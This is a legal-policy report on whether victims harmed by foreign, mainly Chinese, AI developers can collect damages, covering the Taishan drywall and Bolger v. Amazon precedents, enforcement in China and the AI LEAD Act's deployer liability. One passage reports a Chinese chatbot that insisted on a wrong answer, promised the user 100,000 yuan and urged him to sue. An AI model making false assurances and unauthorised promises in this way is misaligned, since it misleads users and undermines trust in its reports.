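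Experts quoted by Law360 credited the sanctions with Taishan's return. But the ban had been in force for seven months by then, which suggests that the sanctions were not enough by themselves. In September 2014 Fallon had certified a nationwide class of homeowners and found that Taishan and its parent companies were a single business enterprise, liable for one another's conduct. A lawyer for one of the parents came forward on 12 February 2015, when Fallon called the hearing on the class's damages. The plaintiffs were asking for more than $1.2 billion. A judgment of that size would have been hard to collect from Taishan alone, but a judgment against the whole group threatened every shipment and bank account that an affiliate had in the United States.

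The parent companies objected that they had not been parties to the case when Fallon issued the contempt order, and that he had based his finding about the group on Taishan's failure to answer questions. Fallon allowed them to reopen the matter. In 2016 he dismissed CNBM Group because foreign states and the companies they directly own are generally immune from suit in American courts. CNBM Group had argued that it did not control the other companies closely enough to answer for their sales (Eastern District of Louisiana, 2016). In 2017 Fallon held that three companies between CNBM Group and Taishan had to answer at least some of the claims, and they appealed. An AI developer owned directly by a foreign government could claim the same immunity, though most AI developers are private companies.

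### Knauf paid sooner and paid more

Knauf, a German manufacturer, had also sold defective drywall made by a Chinese subsidiary. It appeared in court in July 2009, lost a test case over one family's house, and began repairing about 50 homes in a pilot programme. It also wrote to Taishan's parent companies urging them to respond to the lawsuits. The table is based on *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (2020), in which Fallon, in the Eastern District of Louisiana, approved the Taishan settlement.

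| | Knauf | Taishan |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | July 2009 | June 2010; absent again from mid-2014 to February 2015 |
| Main settlement | December 2011 | Terms agreed May 2019, final approval January 2020 |
| Amount | About $1.1 billion | $248 million |
| What owners received | Full repair of the house, or cash | Cash, not enough for full repairs |
| Lawyers' fees | Paid by Knauf in addition | Deducted from the owners' money |

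Taishan's settlement covered 3,948 known claimants. The fees and costs their lawyers requested would leave about $166 million, or $42,000 each on average. Repairing one house in the Knauf test case cost $137,000. Part of the gap came from weaknesses in the claims rather than from Taishan being abroad. Many of the later claimants may have sued too late, and others could not prove who had made their drywall, so the settlement discounted some claims by as much as 80%. But Fallon wrote that the difficulty of collecting was perhaps the most important reason to accept the settlement, since Taishan had "limited or no assets in this country" and China had no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments.

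Both companies' factories were in China, so what each group owned and sold in the United States mattered more than where it made its drywall. JLC's *Chinese Drywall*, an article in a building trade magazine, attributes Knauf's cooperation to how much it had at stake in the American market. Knauf may also have cooperated because courts in Germany, its home country, often enforce American compensation awards.

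Fallon said in 2015 that some homeowners were living in tents in their gardens while they waited, because their insurers would cancel their fire cover if they abandoned their houses.

### Clearview's European fines

Clearview AI has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. European data protection authorities concluded that it had processed people's biometric data unlawfully. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with an order to stop, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Because these are regulatory fines rather than damages, any money would go to governments and not to the people in the photographs.

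Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the European Union, that EU law did not apply to it, and that the decision was unenforceable. It is probably right that American courts would not enforce the decision, because they traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. They are more willing to enforce foreign awards of compensation, so Clearview's escape from the fine does not show that an injured European would fail to collect on a civil judgment.

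In Britain, Clearview did contest the £7.5 million fine that the Information Commissioner imposed in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, reasoning that Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities lay outside British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that Clearview was a private company monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that its customers' status as foreign governments did not exempt it. The regulator had won on jurisdiction after more than three years, but the Upper Tribunal sent the rest of Clearview's appeal back to the lower tribunal, so the ruling did not result in any payment.

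Regulators then turned to people and organisations they could reach. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally liable, and warned that any Dutch organisation using the service could expect a large fine. Sweden had already fined its own police in 2021 for using it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could put the managers at risk of arrest if they travelled to Europe, whereas a fine on the company does not apply to them personally.

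American plaintiffs did better. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a privacy settlement that gave them a stake in Clearview worth an estimated $52 million, because the company did not have the cash to pay them. Clearview had left Europe and had nothing there to lose, but with so little cash it might have struggled to pay €96 million even if a European court could have seized money from its bank account.

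### Whether a Chinese court would enforce the judgment

A Chinese court can recognize a foreign judgment under a treaty or through reciprocity, meaning the other country's courts would do the same for a Chinese judgment. The United States has no such treaty with China, so Americans have to rely on reciprocity. For many years this usually failed, because Chinese judges wanted an example of the foreign country enforcing a Chinese judgment and rarely found one.

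A Chinese company eventually persuaded a federal court in California to enforce a Chinese judgment over a helicopter crash. In 2017 a court in Wuhan cited that decision when it recognized a California default judgment of about $147,000 in a dispute over a sale of shares. A Shanghai court recognized an Illinois judgment the next year. Fallon's worry about collecting in China was therefore somewhat out of date by 2020, but two modest commercial cases gave little assurance that anyone could collect a billion dollars from a state-controlled group.

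The Supreme People's Court relaxed the reciprocity test in guidance issued at the end of 2021. A judge can now find reciprocity if the foreign country's law would allow its courts to recognize a Chinese judgment, even if they have never done so. But a lower court must submit its proposed ruling to the Supreme People's Court for review, which gives the central authorities influence over politically sensitive cases. The guidance does not cover intellectual property judgments, so it would not help Disney and the other studios collect from MiniMax.

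Chinese courts can also refuse to recognize a judgment if the plaintiff did not serve the defendant properly, if the foreign court had no appropriate connection with the dispute, or if recognition would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A plaintiff who sued over an injury at home and waited for the Chinese ministry to deliver the papers should satisfy the first two conditions. A court could use the third to protect a company that the government considers important.

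A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce punitive damages, because the 2021 guidance lets it refuse any part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. If an American jury awarded $20 million in compensation and $80 million in punitive damages against a Chinese developer, the victim could expect to collect at most the $20 million in China. This weakens the argument for multiplying damages to make up for defendants who escape liability, because a Chinese court could refuse to enforce the added amount.

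### The Hague Judgments Convention

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention could make recognition more predictable because it requires each member country to recognize many civil judgments from the others. It has applied in the European Union, except Denmark, since September 2023 and in the United Kingdom since July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention therefore helps a French plaintiff collect from a British firm but not from OpenAI or MiniMax.

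Even if both countries joined, the Convention might not help many victims of AI. A judgment for physical injury or property damage qualifies if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment, but being injured there is not enough. A developer could argue that any mistake happened in its home country, where it designed and trained the model. The victim would reply that the harmful act was the chatbot's answer, delivered to a phone in the victim's own country. No settled case law resolves this. The victim would have a stronger case for enforcement if the developer had consented to the court's jurisdiction or had defended the case without objecting to it, so a developer has good reason to object early or not appear at all.

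The Convention also excludes defamation and privacy, two of the more likely claims against a chatbot's developer, and allows courts to refuse to enforce punitive damages. It covers only civil and commercial matters, so it would not have helped Europe's regulators collect their fines from Clearview.

### Suing in China instead

A victim who sues a Chinese developer in China doesn't need a Chinese court to recognise a foreign judgment. The court has jurisdiction over a company based in its territory and can seize its bank accounts. But the victim must win under the rules the Chinese court applies, and the first widely reported Chinese ruling on AI hallucination favoured the developer.

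In 2025 the plaintiff, Liang, asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400). The court dismissed the claim in a decision made public in January 2026. It held that a chatbot has no legal capacity to make a promise, and that the company had not authorised this promise.

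The rest of the ruling matters more for people with serious injuries. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so China's strict liability rules for defective products did not apply and Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. The court said that developers must work hard to prevent illegal content, but that none can yet rule out ordinary mistakes. For mistakes, it expected clear warnings and the usual technical measures to improve accuracy, and it found that the company had provided both. Liang had also failed to show that the wrong answer caused him any loss.

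That ruling does not settle how a Chinese court would treat a foreigner hospitalized after following a chatbot's medical advice. Chinese courts follow precedent less strictly than American ones, the sum was tiny, and medical advice may call for more care than facts about a campus. Under China's rules on cross-border cases, a judge might also apply the law of the place where the victim was hurt. Still, a foreign plaintiff would have to pay Chinese lawyers and translators, and would have less power to demand the developer's internal documents than in an American court.

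The formula from the start of this report shows what the victim gains and loses by suing in China. In the invented example, a victim with a $100 million claim expected $3.5 million from suing an online seller at home. Suppose that suing in China raises both J and S to 1, but that the chance of winning falls to 0.2 and the court values the same injury at $20 million. The expected payment is then $4 million, only $500,000 more.

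### What a court can threaten

A court can collect most directly when the defendant keeps assets within its jurisdiction. It can order a bank to hand over an account or a sheriff to sell equipment without the defendant's cooperation. A foreign developer can leave less to seize by renting its local servers and sending its revenue home quickly.

Money owed by local customers is harder to move out of reach. A victim with a judgment can ask an American court to order a third party that owes the developer money to pay the victim instead (garnishment). For a developer selling subscriptions, the third party might be Apple or Stripe, which collect payments from users and pass them on later. If Stripe is holding $5 million when the order arrives, the victim gets up to that amount, and may get more if the developer keeps selling. But the money has to belong to the company that lost the lawsuit. MiniMax's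 website subscriptions go to its Singapore affiliate, so someone with a judgment against only the Shanghai company would first have to show that the affiliate should be liable for it, as the drywall plaintiffs tried to do.

A developer's wish to keep selling in a country can get a victim more money than seizing the developer's assets would, but only up to a point. A firm that expects to earn $10 million a year in a country for the next ten years should be willing to pay up to about $100 million to stay, ignoring interest, but if it owes $1 billion, leaving is cheaper. The threat of losing American customers could make a company of MiniMax's size pay for an ordinary injury but probably not for a disaster. The threat is weaker for a firm that can withdraw and lose little, as Clearview did in Europe, and it has little effect on a developer that publishes open weights and has no local customers.

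## Bolger v. Amazon and suing the distributor of a foreign seller's product

In 2016 Angela Bolger paid $12.30 on Amazon for a replacement laptop battery. It exploded a few months later, and she spent two weeks in hospital with severe burns. The seller, a Hong Kong company, ignored her lawsuit. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for the battery even though it had never owned it. A year later the Texas Supreme Court ruled the other way in a very similar case. A victim who can't collect from a foreign AI developer has the same reason to sue whoever distributed the model, such as an app store, a cloud company or a website that hosts free models.

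### An exploding battery in California

Lenoge Technology of Hong Kong listed the battery on Amazon under the seller name "E-Life" and stored its stock in an Amazon warehouse in Oakland. Amazon took Bolger's order, charged her card, shipped the battery in an Amazon box and kept $4.87 of the price. She never dealt with Lenoge and thought she was buying from Amazon. Amazon blocked Lenoge over safety reports weeks before the explosion, but did not email Bolger a warning about the battery until after she had sued.

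Bolger sued several companies in the supply chain. Lenoge and another firm, Herocell, were served but never appeared in court. Serving a third company, in China, would have taken two to three years. The trial judge ruled for Amazon, accepting its argument that it only provided services to the real seller.

In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It considered dictionary definitions of "seller" irrelevant and asked why California makes ordinary retailers strictly liable. One reason is that the retailer may be the only company an injured customer can reach. Amazon's warehouse programme lets foreign firms, such as the absent defendants in Bolger's case, sell to Americans while having little presence in the country. The court thought that a business that profited from the sale should bear the risk that the seller is insolvent or missing.

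Retailers can also make products safer. Amazon tracked complaints, could demand proof that a product met safety standards, and could expel sellers. It had since begun requiring safety certification from new sellers of replacement batteries. Amazon had used some of these powers against Lenoge without being liable for its batteries, so it had other reasons to act, but the court wanted to strengthen the incentive. The court also pointed out that Amazon encourages customers to expect safe products.

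The court's last reason was that Amazon could pass the cost back to its sellers. They had to reimburse Amazon for claims over their products and give it their bank and credit card details, and the larger ones had to carry liability insurance that also covered Amazon. Amazon could also withhold their sales revenue. It could therefore collect from a Hong Kong company without going to a Hong Kong court, at least while the company was still selling. If Amazon couldn't recover the money, a $1 million award would use up its fees on about 205,000 of these batteries.

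Amazon compared itself to an auctioneer or a company that finances equipment, neither of which is strictly liable in California. The court replied that those businesses have no continuing relationship with the supplier and so can't influence product safety, whereas the seller, Lenoge, had sold through Amazon for almost four years.

Bolger still had to prove that the battery was defective. Strict product liability covers only physical injury and property damage, so it would not help someone who lost money by following a chatbot's investment advice. The court expressly left other kinds of websites for later cases.

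A second California appeals court agreed with *Bolger* in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), in an opinion reproduced in Dolan Law Firm's *Amazon Product Liability Case California* (2024). Amazon had neither stored nor shipped the hoverboard in *Loomis*, which makes the case a better precedent than *Bolger* for software, since software has no physical product to store or ship. According to Horvitz & Levy, a law firm, one of the judges wrote separately that the result fits modern tort law's aim of minimising the social cost of accidents.

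### The opposite result in Texas

Morgan McMillan's husband bought a remote control on Amazon from a seller called "USA Shopping 7693". Their 19-month-old daughter opened it and swallowed the battery, which permanently damaged her oesophagus. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote. The seller's account belonged to Hu Xi Jie, who had an address in China and did not answer the lawsuit.

In *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Texas held by five votes to two that Amazon was not a "seller". The majority reasoned that sellers in an ordinary sale are those who give up ownership of the product at some point on its way to the customer. Hu Xi Jie had owned the remote until the McMillans did, so Amazon never owned it. It didn't matter how much of the transaction Amazon controlled. The majority worried that the dissenters' broader definition might make every delivery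 service a seller.

The title rule is easy to apply, but a marketplace can avoid liability under it by never owning the products it handles. Most American courts have still sided with Amazon, according to WSGR's *Are Online Marketplaces Liable for Product Defects?* (2021), though not all of them relied on title. A federal appeals court applying Tennessee law looked instead at how much control Amazon had over a hoverboard and found that it had too little.

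Federal regulators have since moved closer to California's position. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for other sellers, and was responsible for recalling more than 400,000 hazardous items. The decision concerns recalls, so it does not entitle anyone to damages, and Amazon sued in 2025 to overturn it. The INFORM Consumers Act, a federal law in force since 2023, also requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of their high-volume sellers. This helps victims find out whom to sue, but the law applies only to physical goods and does not make foreign sellers pay.

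### Innocent sellers

McMillan had relied on an exception in Texas's "innocent seller" statute. Under this type of law, a retailer is usually not liable for a defective product it did not make, unless it altered or helped design the product, or the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. Many states have similar rules, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Strict Product Liability*. The federal trial judge in McMillan's case thought Hu Xi Jie's failure to appear was a first step towards meeting the exception. But the exception applies only to sellers, so McMillan could not use it against Amazon.

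If a distributor of AI does count as a seller, these statutes could expose it to liability when a foreign developer successfully objects to jurisdiction. For example, if MiniMax persuaded the court that it had no jurisdiction over the company, the Texan injured by its chatbot Talkie could pursue any distributor that the law treats as a seller. That distributor would have good reason to ask, before listing another Chinese app, whether the developer would come to court.

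A developer could also accept jurisdiction, lose the case, and leave its money in China. It would be neither insolvent nor beyond the court's jurisdiction, so a Texas retailer could keep its protection from liability while the victim went unpaid. Under Washington State's statute, a retailer is also liable if the court finds it highly probable that the victim could not enforce a judgment against any manufacturer. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are headquartered in Washington and can always be sued there, although a judge might apply the law of the victim's home state.

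The insolvency exception can also make a distributor liable for an American developer's product. Character.AI's developer is insolvent, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Character.AI* (2026). Someone injured by the app who had not yet settled would have much the same trouble collecting as a victim of an absent Chinese company. Innocent seller statutes put the distributor at risk only when the developer can't pay or can't be reached, so distributors have a reason to prefer solvent developers with local assets. This reduces the advantage foreign developers get from being hard to sue.

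### App stores

Apple reviews the apps in its store, sets the terms for developers, can remove an app at any time, and supplies American iPhone users with nearly all their apps. That is a lot of control under the reasoning in *Bolger*. If the injured user bought a subscription through the store, Apple also handled the payment, usually took a commission, and may still hold some of the developer's money. But DeepSeek's app is free, so Apple has no commission to lose and no revenue to withhold.

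Apple would probably win a strict liability suit over DeepSeek's app in Texas. People who download an app get only a licence to use it, so there may be no sale. Texas courts do sometimes impose strict liability without a sale, for example on a company that gave away samples of a hair product in the hope of future business. But that company had owned the samples, and Apple does not own DeepSeek's app.

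In either state, the victim would first have to persuade the court that an app is a product, which is still an open legal question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties settled before an appeals court could review that distinction.

Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content, is a bigger obstacle for someone harmed by a chatbot app than it was for Bolger. The court held that it did not protect Amazon, because her claim depended on Amazon's part in supplying the battery, not on what Lenoge wrote in the listing. A claim that a chatbot app gave dangerous medical advice is harder to separate from the app's content. If a judge sees the app as a defective product, the victim can argue for strict liability and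 against Section 230, but the victim may lose both arguments if the judge sees it as information from a third party.

Existing cases suggest that an app store is easier to sue for processing payments than for carrying a harmful app. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims against Apple for approving and failing to remove a fake cryptocurrency wallet that stole users' savings. But in 2022 a federal judge in California let users of casino-style apps pursue claims against Apple and Google for processing payments for virtual chips. A victim who paid for a chatbot through Apple could try to build on the second ruling, but it would not help a user of a free app.

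### Cloud marketplaces

Amazon and Microsoft both let business customers use DeepSeek models on their clouds. Each company runs its own copies of the models on its own servers, charges customers for using them, and can add filters or switch the models off. DeepSeek doesn't need to be involved, because it has released its main models under licences that let anyone use them commercially for free.

The cloud company thus has more control over the model than Amazon had over Bolger's battery, and may keep all the revenue. But it can't easily pass the cost of an accident back to the developer. Lenoge had agreed to reimburse Amazon, whereas a developer that gives its model away has made no such promise, and the cloud company owes it no money that could be withheld. An American firm and its customers would then pay for a Chinese developer's mistake. That seems less unfair given that the American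 firm chose the model, could have tested it, and was the one making money from it.

Even in Texas a victim has a reasonable argument. The state's courts have held that a company renting out defective scaffolding can be strictly liable although it never sells it, and a cloud company rents out the use of a model in a similar way. The company would reply that it provides a computing service and that the model is incidental, which excuses a defendant under Texas law. That reply is weaker if customers come specifically for the model and pay a separate price for it. (The victim could also sue the deployer.)

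Section 230 protects a cloud company less well than an app store. Apple delivers a file that someone else wrote, but the cloud company's servers generate the harmful answer when they run the model. The company could argue that the answer still came from DeepSeek, which trained the model. The courts that refused to extend Section 230 to chatbots have not settled this, because their cases involved companies that had built the chatbots themselves.

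Cloud companies may drop a foreign model for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In an order published on 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products, according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026). The agencies must also remove other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. A software firm that wants federal customers therefore has to avoid even free copies of DeepSeek's models. The order pressures American firms that a court can easily reach, but it does not compensate anyone.

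### Free repositories

Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models, most of them free to download. It makes money from paid accounts and computing services. When someone downloads a Chinese model and runs it on their own computer, Hugging Face has not sold the model and does not operate it.

A victim would have a hard time making Hugging Face pay. In California, a company isn't liable just for being a link in the chain of distribution if liability would not serve its usual purposes. Hugging Face may be the only company the victim can reach, and it can remove dangerous models, which favors liability. But it collects no fee that could cover accidents, and it often has no business relationship with the developer. In Texas, the victim might compare the free models to hair-product samples, since both can attract paying customers. Hugging Face would answer that it never owned the models and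 is more like the newspapers and internet providers that the Texas court listed as mere facilitators.

Hugging Face also has the strongest claim to Section 230 immunity, because it passes on someone else's file unchanged. After *Diep*, suing it for failing to remove a model would probably fail too. It is in a weaker position when it runs a model for a paying customer, since it is then acting as a cloud company.

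### Berlin asks Apple and Google to block DeepSeek

Regulators can also pressure a distributor without waiting for an injury. On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, told DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the European Union, did not comply. Kamp did not fine it because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. Clearview had already left European fines unpaid.

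The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June 2025. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets people send platforms such notices, and the platform must then decide what to do. Both companies refused to block the app, according to the commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Her office planned to challenge the refusals through the companies' own complaints procedures. After that, it could turn to an outside dispute settlement body, whose decisions do not bind platforms.

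The law professor Theodore Christakis thinks Kamp was wrong to use an Article 16 notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that such a notice only informs a platform of an allegation, whereas an Article 9 order is binding and the platform can appeal. He would keep Article 9 orders as a last resort against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. He also doubts that DeepSeek committed the violation Kamp alleged, because European guidance does not treat data that a foreign company collects directly from users as a "transfer". If he is right, Apple and Google had a legal reason to refuse as well as a commercial one.

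Kamp could easily reach the distributors. She sent the notices to their Irish subsidiaries, which have substantial assets in Europe. But she had only asked them to act, and a company's local assets don't help a regulator who hasn't given it a binding order. Even if both companies had agreed, Germans could have kept using DeepSeek through its website.

### Copies nobody hosts, and models that hosts drop

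Pressure on distributors works less well once a model's weights are public. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had leaked it through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another. If Hugging Face deleted a model tomorrow, people who already had it could share it the same way. Kamp's office describes a related difficulty in its annual report, which is that erasing one person's data from a published open model may require deleting or retraining every copy. A victim could sue someone who shared the file, but that person may be anonymous and is unlikely to have much money.

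Most businesses would still rather rent a model from a cloud company than look for one on BitTorrent, so liability for distributors would affect much ordinary commercial use. It would have much less effect on people who want a particular model because it is dangerous.

Hosts might also withdraw models that are lawful and useful. Amazon argued in Bolger's case that liability would act as a tax on millions of sellers who had done nothing wrong. The court replied that Amazon could charge more for risky products or stop selling them. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Texas Supreme Court Says Amazon Isn’t the Seller of Marketplace Items*, expects that liability would lead Amazon to restrict or close its marketplace and sell most products itself, which would hurt small businesses and add to Amazon's market power.

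The risk is greater for AI models because a host may receive only a small part of their value. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company earns $500,000 a year from a foreign model worth $20 million a year to its users, and that the model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. If the company is liable, it expects to pay $1 million a year, so it drops the model even though the model does far more good than harm. It could raise its price, but not by much if a competitor offers a similar model from an American developer that has agreed to cover such losses. A free repository has no price to raise and might delete the model over even a small chance of being sued.

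An innocent seller statute would limit these withdrawals mostly to models whose developers are insolvent or out of reach. A foreign developer might then lose its American distributors even if it is careful. It could try to keep them by buying liability insurance that also covers them, as Amazon required its larger sellers to do for Amazon.

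## The AI LEAD Act, the ARCH Act and whether deployers answer for foreign developers

An American company that runs a foreign developer's model usually has money that an American court can reach. Two proposals, neither of which is law, differ on whether a victim should be able to collect it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the Senate, would often make the deployer pay in the developer's place. The ARCH Act, which an advocacy group wrote for state legislatures to copy, would hold developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt the businesses that use their models.

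### American companies running Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over the preceding year these models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the ranking the chairmen relied on, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since people download models they never run.

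The chairmen looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive had already said that it favoured Qwen over ChatGPT because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model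 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

The chairmen worry mainly about national security. For a victim, the important fact is that Alibaba and Airbnb have no obligations to each other. Amazon could withhold a Hong Kong battery seller's revenue, but Airbnb has no revenue of Alibaba's to withhold. This may be changing, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. If those users start paying fees, a court could order them to pay that money to the victim instead.

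### What a victim could claim under the AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. Parents can sue the manufacturer of a faulty toy car that hurts their child, Hawley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*, and he wanted the same rule for AI. (Many toy cars come from China, and the parents may find it easier to sue the shop.)

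Section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lets a victim sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, failing to give adequate warnings, or breaking an express promise about the system. It also makes the developer strictly liable for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer took all possible care.

It is uncertain how strict the fourth ground would be in practice. A victim who blames a careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the bill leaves unclear whether the same requirement applies to a strict liability claim over a design. If so, the strict liability claim would fail in the cases that most concern Gabriel Weil, where nobody yet knows how to make the model safer.

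The bill covers more kinds of harm than ordinary product liability, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so someone who lost money on a chatbot's investment advice could sue. It also covers far more than frontier models, because it defines an AI system as any software, whatever its size, that uses algorithms to make or help make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

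Section 301 lets individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers and deployers in federal court. Because the claim would be federal, Rule 4(k)(2) could allow a court to count a foreign developer's contacts with the whole country. That would help the Texan in the earlier example, who was hospitalized after following advice from MiniMax's chatbot Talkie. Section 201 also makes terms of service unenforceable if they waive a user's rights or restrict where and how the user can sue, so MiniMax couldn't use its terms to send him to arbitration or to a court in Shanghai. But a Chinese court deciding whether to enforce his judgment would not have to follow section 201.

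### When the deployer takes the developer's place

Under section 102, a deployer is liable in its own right if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. Few companies that adapt open-weight models would count as substantially modifying them, because the definition covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and developers publish weights largely so that others can adapt them.

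Anysphere would probably be liable anyway. The bill counts anyone who designs, produces or owns an AI system as its developer, and Anysphere sells Composer 2 as its own product. A person harmed by Composer 2 could sue Anysphere without suing Moonshot.

Under Section 302, a deployer that did nothing wrong can face the same liability the developer would have faced. The section applies when the developer is missing from the lawsuit because the court lacks jurisdiction over it, because it is insolvent, or because it "cannot otherwise be made to answer". If a defect in Qwen injured an Airbnb guest and no American court had jurisdiction over Alibaba, Airbnb could owe everything Alibaba would have owed. Innocent seller statutes have a similar trigger, but they apply to businesses that sell a product, while Section 302 also covers businesses that only use one.

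The judge must dismiss the deployer if it is blameless under section 102 and the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and is able to pay. This works well if the developer is in California, but badly if it behaves like Taishan, the Chinese drywall company, which could afford to pay and refused. If a Chinese developer with billions in Shanghai comes to court, a blameless deployer can get itself dismissed because the developer is solvent. The developer can then lose the case and keep its money in China. Before the dismissal, the victim could argue that a company with no American assets is "otherwise unable to satisfy any likely judgment", but this developer would be unwilling to pay rather than unable.

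A plaintiff might leave the Chinese developer out of the lawsuit and argue that the developer cannot be made to answer. The deployer could respond by bringing the developer into the case and then asking to be dismissed. Congress could close this gap by allowing the dismissal only after the developer has posted security for the claim. It could also borrow Washington State's test for retailers, which is whether the victim could actually enforce a judgment against the manufacturer.

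### A cheap model and a claim nobody can collect

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an Ohio retailer of home-repair supplies wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. It can rent an American model for $900,000 a year or run a free Chinese one on its own servers for $300,000. Each model has a 1% chance per year of giving defective wiring advice that causes $40 million of damage, for which the developer would be liable under section 101.

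| Retailer's yearly cost | American model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected liability under section 302 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| Total if the risk is 2% | $900,000 | $1.1 million |

If the retailer uses the American model, the developer is liable for the fires and the court dismisses the retailer, whereas with the Chinese model the retailer is liable in the developer's place. The Chinese model is still cheaper for the retailer at a 1% risk, but the American one is cheaper if the risk is above 1.5%. Some of the American developer's $900,000 price presumably covers its own expected liability. Without section 302, neither the Chinese developer nor the retailer would have to pay anything for the same risk, so the section removes part of the foreign developer's price advantage by making its American customer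 pay.

If the fires happen, the retailer pays $40 million and perhaps $2 million in legal costs. The bill lets it recover all of this from the developer, but if the court had no jurisdiction over the developer when the homeowners sued, it will usually have none when the retailer sues. The retailer would have to sue in China, where the developer could rely on its open-source licence, which usually disclaims all liability. Section 201 would make an unreasonable disclaimer unenforceable in an American court, but a Chinese judge could apply the licence as written. If the retailer has a 5% chance of recovering its $42 million, the claim is worth $2.1 million before Chinese legal fees.

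The retailer would recover little more if the developer were insolvent, because it would share whatever was left with many other creditors. Most of the facts that make a deployer liable under section 302 also stop it from recovering the money from the developer.

A deployer with some bargaining power can protect itself in advance. It could pay for a hosted version of the model and insist that the developer keep money in an American account, or buy from a cloud company that agrees to cover such claims. It cannot do this for past decisions, but the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A company that installed Qwen in 2025 could therefore face liability that it had no chance to factor into its decision, and making it pay would not deter what it had already done.

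### Small firms and personal users

If the retailer has only $5 million in assets, it treats a $40 million liability as one of $5 million, as in Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof defendants. A 1% risk then costs it $50,000 a year instead of $400,000, and the Chinese model would save it money at any risk below 12%. If the fires happened, the retailer would go bankrupt and the homeowners would recover at most an eighth of their losses. Section 302 would therefore have the least deterrent effect on firms with few assets, which are also the easiest to bankrupt.

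Small firms also have trouble judging the risk. Programmers who used Composer 2 could not easily tell that it was built on a Chinese model, and a restaurant that buys booking software knows even less. The House chairmen recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They proposed it for security, but deployers could also use it to see whose liability they might inherit, and victims could use it to find out whom to sue.

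Several businesses may count as deployers of the same model. A cloud company might run DeepSeek's model on its servers for a software firm, which uses it to build the restaurant's booking assistant. The bill doesn't say which of them is liable in DeepSeek's place. A victim would probably sue the cloud company, which has the most money and is best able to test the model. That would be sensible, but the victim could sue the restaurant instead.

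The definition of a deployer also includes people who use AI for personal purposes. Suppose a woman lets an assistant built on a free Chinese model write her posts on a neighbourhood forum, and it invents a criminal record for the man next door. The bill covers harm to reputation. If the developer is out of reach, the neighbour could try to make her pay what the developer would have owed him, even if she had no reason to suspect a problem. The section provides that a deployer "may" be held liable, which perhaps lets a judge refuse. It would be safer to limit the section to businesses, or to businesses above a certain size.

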